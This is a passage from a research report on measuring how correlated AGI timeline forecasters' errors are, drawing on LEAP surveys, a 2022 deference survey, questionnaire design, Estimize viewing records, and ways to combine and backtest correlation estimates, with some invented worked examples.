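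### LEAP's repeat respondents

LEAP avoids the problem of changing crowds because the same people's answers can be compared over time. In summer 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10.

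Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Individual changes were much larger than the average shift. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the shares of large rises and falls imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The correlation between two people's changes, without subtracting the average shift, is then about 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.9²), or 0.05, for experts and about 0.16 for superforecasters. Some of the individual variation is probably noise, since few people would give identical probabilities nine months apart even if nothing had happened. Removing that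 noise would raise both correlations.

These correlations cover only one nine-month period, in which companies released many models, so they can't show which release mattered or how closely panelists' forecasts would move together after a bigger surprise. The question also concerns AI's impact by 2040 rather than the date of AGI.

The gap between the two groups' averages roughly halved, from 0.36 points to 0.17. Superforecasters may have seen the same new evidence as experts and found it more surprising. They could also have read the experts' answers from the first survey, which the institute had published, and moved towards them. To tell these explanations apart, the institute could ask panelists whether they had looked at the earlier results, or compare superforecasters who had with those who hadn't.

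### The METR update of 8 May 2026

The timing of one METR result may help with the reflection problem. On 8 May 2026, while LEAP's spring survey was still open, METR published an estimate that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of up to 3.1 hours with 80% reliability. The survey had given panelists a starting figure of 1.5 hours for the longest task AI could complete at that reliability. Panelists who answered in the first 18 days couldn't have seen the new estimate, but those who answered in the last four could have.

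The result was a substantial surprise because it came about seven months earlier than the median expert's forecast implied. That expert expected AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If growth from 1.5 hours in April to that level had been steadily exponential, AI would have reached 3.1 hours in early December.

The institute's summary gives one median for the whole survey period, but the individual answers could be split at 8 May. The first step would be to compare forecasts for the 2026 record from before and after that date, to see whether panelists noticed METR's update. Any forecast below 3.1 hours was already wrong by then, so the share of late respondents who gave such a forecast would show roughly how many had missed or ignored the update.

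The next step would be to compare early and late respondents' AGI dates. If late respondents expected longer time horizons but gave the same AGI dates, METR's data would have little influence on the panel's view of AGI. If both forecasts shifted, dividing the AGI shift by the time-horizon shift would estimate METR's weight from people's forecasts, instead of guessing it from what they wrote. For example, if late respondents' dates were seven months sooner for the eight-hour milestone and two months sooner for AGI, the weight would be about 0.3.

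The survey is probably too small to detect such a change in AGI dates. Suppose 300 experts and superforecasters took part, 60 of them on or after 8 May, and their AGI dates had a standard deviation of 20 years. The difference between the early and late averages would have a standard error of 2.9 years. Even someone who extrapolated METR's trend to AGI would move their date by only about seven months. A change in forecasts of the 2026 record would probably be easier to detect. If those forecasts had a standard deviation of 2 hours, the standard error would be about 0.3 hours, small enough to detect a shift of an hour.

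Late respondents may differ from early ones in other ways. They might be busier, less interested in the survey or more likely to work at AI companies, and experts might have answered sooner than superforecasters. The analyst could compare early and late respondents in other LEAP surveys to see how much they usually differ. If late respondents normally give AGI dates two years later than early respondents do, but this time gave dates only one year later, the estimated effect of the update would be one year. Answers from the summer 2025 survey could also show whether the two groups already disagreed.

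Another check is to compare the groups' answers to questions that METR's result shouldn't affect. One such question in the same survey was whether AI would make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships. If late respondents were also unusually optimistic about that, the difference between the groups probably has little to do with METR's result.

Other problems are harder to fix. Many panelists may have known before 8 May that Mythos was a strong model and raised their forecasts in advance, which would make the update look less influential than it was. Some late respondents may have relied on the survey's starting figure and never checked METR's website. Others may have read commentary about the result, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of METR's data and other people's reactions. Panelists who began the survey before 8 May and finished it later could not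 be assigned to either group unless the institute recorded when they answered each question.

The Forecasting Research Institute could run a cleaner test by randomly choosing which panelists see a new METR result in a question's background information. Both groups would then include early and late respondents, so any difference between the groups' average answers beyond chance would come from seeing the result.

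## Can forecasters report which sources they relied on?

Some of what forecasters share leaves no public trace, such as a private conversation or a date suggested by a chatbot. The most direct way to find out about it is to ask them. Their answers are easy to collect and can fill gaps in a source graph, but people don't always know where their views came from, and some don't like to admit that they borrowed them.

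### The deference survey of 2022

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss the risks of AI, answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most common answers were the respondent's own "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra, who developed the biological anchors forecast. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer.

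Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Holden Karnofsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each came up at least roughly twice as often as any source further down the list. Metaculus was among those further down. Clarke had expected more people to name it, and more to name the large surveys of AI researchers.

Clarke also calculated a weighted version, which gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The results were broadly similar, with small changes in the order. Neither version measures how much people relied on each name. Someone who relied 90% on Cotra and 5% on Kokotajlo would give the same first two answers as someone who relied 40% on Cotra and 35% on Kokotajlo.

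Some of the sources that respondents named also relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke grouped them in another version of the results. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report, and another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to people in these clusters. If so, respondents who chose those less popular sources were indirectly deferring to the clusters too.

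Anyone could take the survey, so the results don't show how common deference was even among users of the two forums. The results are also out of date, because respondents answered before GPT-4, METR's time horizons and the AI 2027 scenario existed, when few people could have asked a capable AI system when AGI would arrive. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

### Independent impressions

Clarke (2022) had announced the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, which argued for being open about deference. Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's dates as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", where ten was a guess. If so, they would be too confident in their dates, and groups of people who talk to each other would converge for no good reason.

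A commenter on the post wrote that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Most could only say that smart people they trusted believed it, and a couple traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later, so they had deferred to someone who was right. But anyone who counted theirs as a dozen separate opinions would have greatly overestimated the evidence.

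Clarke suggested that people who give a date also say how they arrived at it. For example, someone might explain that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model, got a median of 2030, and don't know whether they accept all of the model's assumptions.

An independent impression is what someone would believe if they ignored the fact that other people hold particular opinions. An all-things-considered belief takes those opinions into account. According to *Independent impression* (2022), an entry in the EA Forum's reference pages, the term goes back to a 2008 discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias. A person can reasonably act on their all-things-considered belief while telling others their independent impression, so that the others don't count the same opinion twice.

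The word "independent" is misleading here, because an independent impression can include other people's arguments and data. Two people who find the same report convincing can both truthfully give an independent impression, but if the report is wrong, both will err in the same direction. Collecting independent impressions therefore removes the correlation caused by deference, but not the correlation caused by shared evidence or bias.

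*Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) similarly recommends that people who adjust a probability in response to others' opinions also share the unadjusted one. It also suggests that they say what would make them stop deferring to someone, such as a visible error in that person's main argument. Some AI forecasters already distinguish between their views before and after deferring. One who gives about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years says this figure is close to their view before deference, and that deferring would make their median somewhat later.

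### Counting indirect deference

Suppose Mina works out an AGI date without deferring to anyone. Omar gives Mina's date 60% weight and his own impression 40%. Ruth, who has never heard of Mina, weights Omar's date and her own impression equally. Mina's date then has 30% weight in Ruth's, because it makes up 60% of Omar's.

| | Mina's impression | Omar's impression | Ruth's impression |
|---|---|---|---|
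| Mina's date | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Omar's date | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Ruth's date | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Average of the three dates | 63% | 20% | 17% |

In a survey like Clarke's, Omar would name Mina and Ruth would name Omar, so Mina and Omar would seem equally influential, although Mina's impression has more than three times as much weight in the average as Omar's. If Mina's impression is six years too early and the other two are correct, the average date will be 3.8 years too early, compared with two years if nobody had deferred. If the three impressions are independent and equally accurate, the formula for source weights gives a correlation of 0.49 between Mina's and Ruth's errors.

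If the error in each independent impression has a standard deviation of 8 years, the error in the average of the three dates has a standard deviation of 5.5 years, compared with 4.6 for a plain average of the impressions. But people often defer because the other person knows more. If the standard deviation is 4 years for Mina and 12 for each of the others, it is 4.0 years for the average after deference and 5.8 for the plain average of the impressions. An analyst who collects both kinds of date can choose how much weight to give Mina, instead of accepting the weight that resulted from the chain.

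Forecasters can also defer to one another in a circle. If Mina gives Ruth's date a weight of 20%, the three dates depend on one another, and the analyst has to solve three equations together. Ruth's own impression then makes up 53% of her date rather than 50%, because some of it comes back to her through Mina and Omar. Ruth could not report this without knowing whom the other two relied on, so a survey also has to question the people whom respondents name.

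### A questionnaire for AGI forecasters

A short questionnaire could collect the data for such a table. Forecasters should all use the same definition of AGI, and give their first estimate of its arrival date before seeing a list of sources or anyone else's forecast.

| Question | What the answer provides |
|---|---|
| What is your median date, ignoring what other people believe? | Independent impression |
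| What is it after taking their opinions into account? | All-things-considered belief |
| Divide 100 points among your own judgement and the people, data, models, forecasting sites and AI tools you relied on. | Weights |
| For each person you named, did you use their date, their arguments or both? | Deference or shared evidence |
| If your most important source proved worthless, what would your date be? | Check on its weight |
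| If that source had pointed to a date five years later, how much later would yours be? | Second check on its weight |
| Which AI models did you consult, and did you see their dates before choosing yours? | Links through AI systems |
| What method did you use, and what did you assume? | Possible shared bias |

The list of sources should name specific ones, such as METR's time horizons, METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's dates and Metaculus, and leave space for others. Respondents who used an AI tool should give the model's version and say whether it searched the web.

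Comparing a forecaster's answers can reveal inconsistencies. Suppose someone's final date is 2034, and they give 40 of their 100 points to METR's data, which they think point to 2030. Their other evidence must then point to about 2036.7, because 40% of 2030 plus 60% of 2036.7 is 2034. If METR's data proved worthless, their date should move almost three years later. Someone who says it wouldn't move at all has probably given METR's data too many points.

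The check fails when all of a person's evidence points to the same date, because removing any one source then doesn't change the forecast. The question about a five-year shift still works, because a source with a weight of 40% should move the forecast by two years whatever date the other evidence points to.

We can also check the weights a forecaster reports against how far they moved from their own impression. Suppose their impression is 2040, the people they defer to say 2030 on average, and their final date is 2034. The forecaster moved six of the ten years toward the others' average, so the weights they give to other people's dates should add up to about 60%. The total may be lower if forecasters underestimate how much they defer.

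The questionnaire should avoid the word "defer" where possible. Another commenter on Clarke's 2022 post pointed out that the word can mean adopting someone's probability or treating it as extra evidence, and the two can have opposite effects. Suppose you think an event is 90% likely and an expert says 70%. Adopting the expert's probability lowers yours to 70%. But if the expert has separate evidence and you both started from 50%, you should multiply the odds, 9 to 1 and 7 to 3, which raises your probability to about 95%. Asking forecasters for their probabilities before and after considering other people's views avoids this confusion.

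Forecasters' reports of their sources should also allow negative weights, because some people become more confident in a view when a critic they distrust argues against it. A commenter suggested, for example, that AI safety researchers might expect AGI sooner after hearing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that current systems can't lead to it.

Researchers could also ask for a correlation directly, along with a meta-prediction. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of getting people to judge how strongly two variables are related, and found that simply asking for a correlation was the most accurate. The experiments concerned variables in general rather than the errors of two forecasters, so they only mildly support using this method here. Researchers might ask AGI forecasters, "If Metaculus turns out to be ten years too early, how many years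 too early do you expect to be?"

Any such questionnaire needs a trial run. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers describes asking test respondents to talk aloud while they answer, so that the organisers can hear how they understand each question. Wording can change people's answers about AI, so the trial could also give half the respondents the points question and ask the other half for a ranking with percentages, to see whether the two formats produce similar weights.

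### What people can't or won't report

Several commenters doubted that people can tell when they are deferring. One argued that someone who hears technical reasons for an AGI date may think the reasons changed their mind, when they were using them as an excuse to adopt the speaker's opinion. The reasons may also be one-sided, since a person who argues for an early date may not mention the best arguments for a late one. *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests some warning signs of deference, such as associating an idea with a particular person or being unable to recall the evidence for it.

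The boundary between impression and deference is also vague. The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on a 2009 LessWrong post about the distinction, asked how to classify something you recently looked up in an encyclopedia, compared with something you vaguely remember looking up long ago. Respondents in 2022 may have drawn the line in different places. Someone who had read Cotra's report carefully could honestly have answered either "Cotra" or "inside view".

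Prestige probably pushed people towards answering "inside view". Clarke was surprised by how many respondents gave that answer, and thought one reason might be that "it's cool to say you have inside views". Anonymity wouldn't fully solve this, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. One LessWrong user later wrote that they had perhaps been too eager to claim an inside view, and that they really had confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and intuitions picked up from those around them, including Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows how someone who reports an inside view may be deferring to the same two people whom other respondents named.

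Forecasters can report their sources accurately and still seem more independent than they are. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the correlation between two judges using five factors, including how many cues they have and how they weight them. The most important factor was how strongly the cues are correlated with each other. If one AGI forecaster reports relying on METR's time horizons and another on a combined benchmark score, they name different sources, but both measures tend to rise when a company releases a better model.

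Asking forecasters about their methods may reveal more than asking about their careers. Booker and Meyer (1988), in *Sources of and effects of interexpert correlation*, found that experts' answers were related to both the steps and the assumptions they used to solve a problem, but not to any feature of their professional backgrounds. Experts with more accurate assumptions gave more accurate answers. A panel of economists, programmers and neuroscientists could therefore be less varied than it looks if they all extrapolate the same trend.

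Meyer and Booker (1990) caution in *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment* that this finding depends on how finely the analyst describes each expert's method. In both of their studies, which used intensive interviews, the experts' methods had nothing in common once the descriptions became detailed enough. Two AGI forecasters may match if the analyst records only "extrapolated a trend", but not if the record includes the starting year and the doubling time. Meyer and Booker recommend choosing the level of detail before the analysis and keeping to it. Finer detail may be unobtainable anyway, because experts may be unable to describe their thinking that precisely or the interview may take too long.

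Meyer and Booker also warn against inferring dependence from clusters of answers. If five experts give probabilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.65, the clustering alone doesn't justify treating them as two independent opinions, because the numbers don't show why the answers cluster. Meyer and Booker suggest comparing the clusters with characteristics that might explain them, and also with randomly chosen characteristics that nobody suspects. If AGI dates cluster as neatly by the respondents' university subject as by their main source, the match with the source is weak evidence that the source produced the clusters.

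### What viewing records show

Some websites record what forecasters looked at, so researchers don't have to rely on forecasters' memories. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a site where people forecast companies' quarterly earnings. They examined 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users between March 2012 and March 2015. Each company had a page showing its past earnings, other users' forecasts and the average of those forecasts. For a typical earnings announcement, users made about 36% of the forecasts after viewing this page for more than five seconds.

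Da and Huang measured how much weight users gave to private information by comparing each forecast's error with its distance from the average forecast at the time. If a user weights private information correctly, the two are unrelated. A user who gives it too much weight tends to overshoot in the direction they depart from the average. The results imply that users who hadn't viewed the page gave private information about 1.7 times the ideal weight, compared with about 1.2 times for users who had.

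Users who viewed the page made slightly more accurate individual forecasts, but the average of their forecasts was less accurate. Da and Huang split the forecasts for each announcement by whether the user had viewed the page first, and the average of the forecasts made without viewing it was closer to the truth 59% of the time. The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Viewing the page reduced the average squared error, but it reduced the variance by more.

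People with little private information might be more likely to look at the page, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. They hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users and matched each "blind" forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see other users' forecasts. The blind average was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a probability below 0.01% of this happening by chance, but a simple coin-toss calculation gives about 2%, which is still reasonable evidence. Estimize switched to hiding forecasts at first in November 2015. Its average beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time in the year after the switch.

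In a pilot with 13 companies, users who had forecast without seeing anyone else's forecasts could revise their own after seeing them. The questionnaire similarly asks for a date before and after deferring to others. Across 104 pairs of forecasts, users gave their private information about 47% as much weight in the revised forecast as in the blind one. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two, though the difference was often tiny. For Apple, the errors were 7.44 and 7.45 cents a share.

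Da and Huang also used viewing records to trace indirect influence. They applied PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives users a higher score if many others view their forecasts, especially if those viewers are influential. Mina would score well because Omar viewed her forecasts, even though Ruth never did. Influential users were no more accurate than others, so following them didn't automatically improve a forecast.

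Viewing records and self-reports have different gaps:

| | Viewing records | Self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pages seen on the site and then forgotten | Included | Missing |
| Conversations and reading elsewhere | Missing | Included if remembered |
| Influence on the forecast | Unknown without an experiment or further analysis | The forecaster's own estimate |
| Pressure to seem independent | No effect | May hide deference |

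The blind users on Estimize could still see Wall Street's average forecast, and nobody recorded what they read on other sites. Outside information like this would be a bigger problem for AGI forecasts, because people form their views on AGI over years of reading and conversation. Company earnings also resolve every quarter, so the effects found on Estimize may not be the same size for forecasts of AGI dates.

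Da and Huang didn't ask users what they had relied on, so their study can't show how accurate such answers are. A forecasting site could test this by recording which background links people open and later asking them to name their sources. Suppose 60% of those who opened METR's page named it. If people forget independently of one another, two forecasters who both opened the page would both name it 36% of the time, so counting shared names would miss almost two-thirds of such pairs. Assuming nobody named the page without opening it, the analyst could correct for this by dividing the share of pairs in which both named it by 0.36. If that share was 18%, both members had probably opened the page in about half of all pairs.

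## How can the proxies be combined and tested?

No single proxy covers every reason AGI forecasters might err together, so an analyst would want several. As with forecasts, combining proxies helps most when their errors differ. An analyst could test the combined estimate on questions that have already resolved, or on simulated forecasters whose error correlation is known.

### What each proxy detects

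| Proxy | Detects | Misses | Which way it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of forecasts across questions | Shared evidence and deference, without separating them | Shared bias; takes ignorance from an assumed total uncertainty | Either way, depending on that assumption |
| Slope of meta-predictions | Evidence that forecasters know they share | Shared ignorance, shared bias | Often too low, but too high if people ignore what their own evidence suggests about others |
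| Errors on resolved questions | Evidence, bias, ignorance and deference, all mixed together | Whatever is specific to AGI | Too high after a surprising year, too low after an unsurprising one |
| Source graph | Cited evidence, acknowledged deference | Shared ignorance, most shared bias, uncited sources | Usually too low |
| Joint revisions after model releases | New evidence and deference, without separating them | Older evidence, shared ignorance, most shared bias | Either way |
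| Forecasters' own reports | Evidence and deference they remember, similar methods | Shared ignorance, influences they forget or hide | Usually too low |

Only errors on resolved questions directly reflect both shared ignorance and shared bias. Even if the other five proxies all gave a low correlation, shared ignorance and bias could still be large.

An analyst can allow for ignorance by assumption. Suppose facts that nobody knows account for a share g of every forecaster's error variance, and the rest of two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r₀. The full correlation is then

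r = g + (1 − g) × r₀

If g is 0.3, two forecasters who share no evidence still have a correlation of 0.3. Nobody knows g for AGI, so the analyst should try several values. The covariance method already includes ignorance in its assumed total uncertainty, so adding this allowance to its result would count ignorance twice.

### Proxies that use the same written reasons

An analyst could draw a source graph from forecasters' rationales, count the arguments that two rationales share, and ask a language model to rate how similar they are. The three results would probably agree, but none would reflect a private conversation that neither forecaster wrote about. All three would also overstate the shared information if two people cited the same famous report to justify dates they had already chosen.

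The formula for averaging forecasts also applies to averaging proxies. If each of the three methods estimates a correlation with a typical error of 0.2, and their errors are independent, the average of the three estimates has a typical error of 0.12. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is 0.19, barely better than the 0.2 from a single method.

A questionnaire adds some information because it can cover things the rationales left out. But the same people answer it, and someone who didn't mention a friend who influenced them in a rationale may not mention them in the questionnaire either. Viewing records, errors on resolved questions and the timing of revisions are better checks because they don't depend on what forecasters choose to report.

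### An illustrative example with four forecasters

In an invented example, Dina and Emil both extrapolate METR's time horizons to get an AGI date. Farah relies mainly on expert surveys but often talks to Emil, and Goran uses the history of earlier technologies. An analyst wants a range for the error correlation of each of the six pairs.

The first step is to choose a range for the correlation between forecasters' errors before looking at any proxy. Published figures for human forecasters vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites 0.1 to 0.3, but a study of economists implies much higher values. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. As they averaged more forecasts, the squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60% for inflation. If every pair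 of forecasters is equally correlated, these percentages imply correlations of about 0.8 and 0.6.

Wilson's *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (2017) examined all the studies in a database at Delft University of Technology. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) summarises one of its results as correlations of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the studies, but does not specify whether this applies to every pair of experts or only some. An analyst who takes all these figures seriously might start with a correlation of 0.6 for every pair, with a 90% range from 0.12 to 0.85.

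The analyst then collects evidence from a source graph, a questionnaire and 20 resolved questions. For Dina and Emil, the source graph gives a correlation of 0.70 and the questionnaire gives 0.60. A 30% allowance for ignorance raises these to 0.79 and 0.72. Their errors on the resolved questions correlate at 0.80, which needs no allowance because it already reflects ignorance.

Next, the analyst judges how noisy each figure is, using the same inverse hyperbolic tangent scale as for errors on resolved questions. The starting range corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.35. The analyst assigns 0.4 to both the source graph and the questionnaire, but their mistakes are probably correlated, at perhaps 0.7, so their average still has a standard deviation of 0.37.

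The 20 resolved questions provide less information than 20 independent questions would. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that 18 to 21 test questions in three social science studies were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones, because the same events affected several answers. If the 20 AI questions are equivalent to 12 independent ones, chance alone gives the measured correlation a standard deviation of 0.33. The analyst raises this to 0.45 because forecasters' errors may be more or less correlated on AGI questions than on questions that resolve sooner.

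Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives the starting value 40% of the weight, the average of the source graph and questionnaire 36%, and the resolved questions 24%. For Dina and Emil, the three transformed values are 0.69, 0.99 and 1.10. Their weighted average is 0.90, which converts back to a correlation of 0.72. The table gives the results for all six pairs. Its first two columns already include the ignorance allowance.

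| Pair | Source graph | Questionnaire | Resolved questions | Combined estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina and Emil | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.49–0.85 |
| Dina and Farah | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.29–0.77 |
| Dina and Goran | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17–0.72 |
| Emil and Farah | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.33–0.79 |
| Emil and Goran | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.13–0.69 |
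| Farah and Goran | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28–0.77 |

The questionnaire raised the estimate for Emil and Farah because Farah's published reasons didn't mention their conversations. Farah and Goran share few sources but made similar errors on resolved questions, which could come from a shared bias or luck.

The ranges are still wide. The average correlation is 0.57, which makes the four forecasters worth about 1.5 independent ones. They would be worth 2.2 if all six correlations were at the low ends of their ranges, and 1.2 if all six were at the high ends. The six estimates could easily be wrong in the same direction, since they all depend on the same starting value and the same allowance for ignorance. For example, raising the allowance from 30% to 50% would raise the estimate for Emil and Goran from 0.45 to 0.52.

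### Shrinkage and valid matrices

Starting every pair at 0.6 is a form of shrinkage. With a larger group, the analyst could instead shrink towards the group's own average, as with errors on resolved questions. Ledoit and Wolf (2003), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, recommend this for share prices. Their argument is that when there are many shares and few months of data, the most extreme estimates tend to be extreme because they contain the most error. Each shrunken correlation is

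δ × average correlation + (1 − δ) × measured correlation

The weight δ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are noisier. If the average correlation is 0.57 and δ is 0.7, a measured correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.68. In tests with 30 to 500 shares and 60 months of returns, portfolios built this way had better returns for their risk than portfolios built from the raw estimates, whatever the number of shares. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has a similar shortage of data, with far more people than resolved questions.

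When data are very scarce, it may be best to set δ to 1 and give every pair the same correlation. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* found that using one common correlation, while allowing for differences in skill, beat other ways of combining macroeconomic and experimental forecasts. However, a single correlation hides cliques, and Ledoit and Wolf warn against using one for mixtures of different assets, such as shares and bonds. An analyst might therefore shrink correlations among AGI modelling groups towards one average and correlations among survey respondents towards another.

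The finished table of correlations, called a correlation matrix, also has to be possible. Suppose an analyst estimates a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between B and C, and 0.2 between A and C. Each figure is plausible alone, but if A and C both resemble B that closely, they must also resemble each other. The lowest possible correlation between them is

0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.62

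An impossible matrix can give a pooled date a negative error variance, which no real variance can be. For example, if each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 8 years, adding A's and C's dates and subtracting B's gives a pooled date with a calculated error variance of −12.8 squared years. A program searching for the most accurate combination would choose a combination like this. *What is a correlation matrix* (2020) describes the same problem in finance, where an inconsistent matrix can make an investment portfolio appear to have negative risk.

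The standard test is to calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, which are the error variances of certain combinations of the forecasts, in units of one forecaster's variance. None of them may be negative. The combined estimates for the four forecasters pass, with a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.27, but some values within their 90% ranges are incompatible. If the correlation is 0.85 between Dina and Emil and 0.69 between Emil and Goran, it must be at least about 0.21 between Dina and Goran, which rules out 0.17. An analyst exploring the ranges should therefore vary the whole matrix and discard impossible versions.

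An analyst can repair an impossible correlation matrix by replacing it with the valid matrix that requires the smallest total squared change. Shrinkage, which moves the correlations toward their average, also works. Moving A, B and C's correlations a third of the way to their average of 0.67 gives 0.82, 0.82 and 0.36, a combination that is just barely possible.

### How much precision is needed?

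How precise the estimate must be depends on its purpose. The second column below gives the error of a simple average of ten forecasters, each with a standard deviation of 8 years. The third column is for two forecasters, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 years, and gives the weight on the better one that minimises the error of their weighted average.

| Error correlation | Error of the average of ten (years) | Best weight on the better of two |
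|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 61% |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 140% |

A rough estimate of the correlation is enough to describe how uncertain an average is. If the correlation is between 0.4 and 0.8, the average's standard deviation is between 5.4 and 7.2 years. Assuming independence would give 2.5 years, less than half the true figure. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) found the same problem when combining 85 people's estimates on 180 questions. Models that assumed independence were overconfident.

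A rough estimate is also enough to decide how many forecasters to consult. If every pair of forecasters has correlation r, even an unlimited number of them provide only as much information as 1/r independent forecasters, which is 2.5 when r is 0.4 and 1.25 when r is 0.8. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that such limits tend to be very low. Among the professional economists, Diebold and colleagues found that 5 to 10 forecasters provided most of the available gain.

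Choosing unequal weights requires a much more precise estimate of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 140% on the better forecaster and −40% on the other. If an analyst used those weights and the true correlation was 0.4, the pooled date would have a standard deviation of 10.3 years, compared with 7.5 for a simple average. With ranges as wide as those in the example, equal weights are safer unless there is clear evidence that one forecast mostly copies another.

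### Testing the proxies on resolved questions

A backtest would show whether the proxies could have predicted which forecasters' errors would be correlated. The analyst picks long-range AI questions that have since resolved and calculates the proxies using only data from before a cut-off date. For the 2022 tournament, the analyst would use the teams' written reasons and participants' forecasts up to the end of October 2022 to predict how correlated each pair's errors would be, then compare that with the correlation of their actual errors.

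One resolved question isn't enough to show which pairs of forecasters usually err together. On the Olympiad question, for example, nearly all the participants erred in the same direction, so the result doesn't distinguish some pairs from others.

The analyst should choose the method before looking at any outcomes. If a recent language model labels the written reasons, it might also treat arguments that turned out badly as more alike, because its training data covers events after 2022. A model trained before those events would avoid this.

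The proxies should do better than assuming that every pair has the same correlation. To check that a good result isn't luck, the analyst can randomly shuffle the participants' names many times and see how often the proxies do as well. Ordinary significance tests would be misleading because the 14,196 pairs come from only 169 people.

Even a perfect proxy would look mediocre with so few questions. If the 38 questions are independent and noise accounts for 71% of the variation in measured correlations between pairs, a proxy that matched every true correlation would have a correlation of only about 0.53 with the measured ones. If the 38 questions carried only as much information as 24 independent ones, this would fall to about 0.44.

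Adding similar questions helps only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they provide no more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are added. This limit applies to scoring experts' calibration, so it is only a rough guide to measuring correlations between forecasters. With 15 independent questions, a measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.85. A good backtest therefore needs questions on different subjects and from several periods.

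Several existing datasets could support at least part of such a test.

| Dataset | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 people, 38 resolved questions, forecasts up to three years ahead | Few AI questions, reasons summarised by team |
| LEAP | 339 experts in 2025, monthly surveys, individual written reasons | Most long-range questions are still open |
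| Good Judgment Project | 78 events in its second year, known team membership | World politics rather than AI |
| ForecastBench | 181 resolved questions with both human and AI forecasts | Mostly not about AI |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Quarterly forecasts over more than 50 years | Economics only, and people stay for an average of 15 quarters |

LEAP should eventually be the best of these for AI, because the same people give both forecasts and reasons. For now, political tournaments are more practical for testing proxies that use written reasons, and Karvetski (2022) has already analyzed the language of top forecasters' rationales in them by computer. The economists' survey is better for testing joint revisions, because participants forecast each quarter several times before it arrives. ForecastBench could be used to compare people with AI systems, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity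 under Uncertainty* (2026) has already used its 181 questions to study how well their forecasts complement each other.

Nobody seems to have published a backtest of this kind for people who forecast AGI. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) comes closest, but it studied AI models. It used seven general benchmarks to form groups of models that reason differently, then tested those groups on two separate sets of forecasting questions. Keeping the forecasting questions out of the selection is the right design, but the experiment tested whether diverse groups forecast well, not which pairs of models err together.

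Some evidence also suggests that written discussion can help predict a crowd's errors. *When Crowds Fail* used 14 features of discussions on a forecasting site, such as the number of comments per prediction and how informal the language was. These features explained 28.6% of the variation in the crowd's accuracy on questions set aside for testing. This is encouraging for proxies that use text, but a crowd can be inaccurate whether or not its members make the same mistakes.

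Wilson's study of the Delft database gives indirect evidence that correlations are worth measuring. In studies where experts' errors were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts.

### Simulations with known overlap

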